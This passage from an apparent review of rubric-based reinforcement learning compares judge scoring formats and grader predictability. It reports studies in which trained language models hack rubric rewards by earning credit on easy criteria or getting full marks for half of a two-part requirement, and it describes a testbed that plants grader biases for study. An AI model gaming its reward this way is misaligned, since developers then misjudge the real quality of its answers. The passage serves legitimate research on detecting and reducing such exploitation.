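The final rubric may not be the best one to start with, either. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that retraining a model from scratch on an adaptive run's final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the adaptive method's gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another. This result and the frozen weights in Focal Reward suggest that it may be misguided to search for one ideal set of weights when the answers keep changing.

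### What carries over from the judge to the trained model

A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two judges. They varied how the judges marked each criterion and measured both the judges' agreement with three stronger models and the quality of the trained models.

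Ratings from 0 to 10 trained better models than yes-or-no marks in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight, even though that judge was less accurate with ratings in every medical and science setting. Ratings also produced fewer tied answers in all eight training settings. For GRPO, a slightly less accurate score that separates two answers can be more useful than an accurate one that ties them. Many of the differences between the trained models were small, and some were within the variation between repeated runs.

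The judge's reply format also mattered. In 12 of 16 settings, models trained best when the judge gave its mark before explaining it. Marking all the criteria in one request beat separate requests in only 6 of 16 comparisons and produced more groups with identical rewards. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially towards criteria early or in the middle of the list. A criterion's place in the rubric can therefore raise its pass rate and change its effective weight.

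### Predictability as an aid and a risk

A grader that follows a few known weights is easier to audit. A developer can calculate which trade-offs it rewards, find a weight with the wrong sign before training, and notice when a criterion no longer distinguishes between answers. Known flaws are also useful in research. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that builds chosen biases into a grader so that researchers can watch how a model learns to exploit them.

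The same regularity helps the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that when each criterion has a fixed weight, a model can earn points on easy criteria instead of meeting the one that matters. Hiding the weights offers little protection, because the model learns from thousands of scored answers, the same kind of evidence a researcher would use to estimate the weights by regression.

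But exploitation depends heavily on whether the judge's marks are right. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same formula and two different judges. Every 25 steps, they measured how often three stronger judges all rejected the credit the model had just begun to receive on individual criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error was giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement. The reward was an equally predictable sum of the marks under both judges, so the sum alone can't explain the difference.

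Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the problem of criteria missing from the rubric. AI judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Xia and colleagues' comparison roughly tests whether making the reward harder to predict helps. Randomly leaving out criteria does this, and it beat the plain sum on all four tests. The equal-groups formula, which is fully predictable, beat random omission on three tests and did about as well on the fourth. On this evidence, correcting lopsided weights is a better defence than hiding them.

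A predictable grader can also stay accurate while the model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses an answer key to check a judge's estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct, across 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. Longer answers earned no extra reward. The developers could verify this only because the questions had known answers, and the tasks that most need rubrics usually have none.
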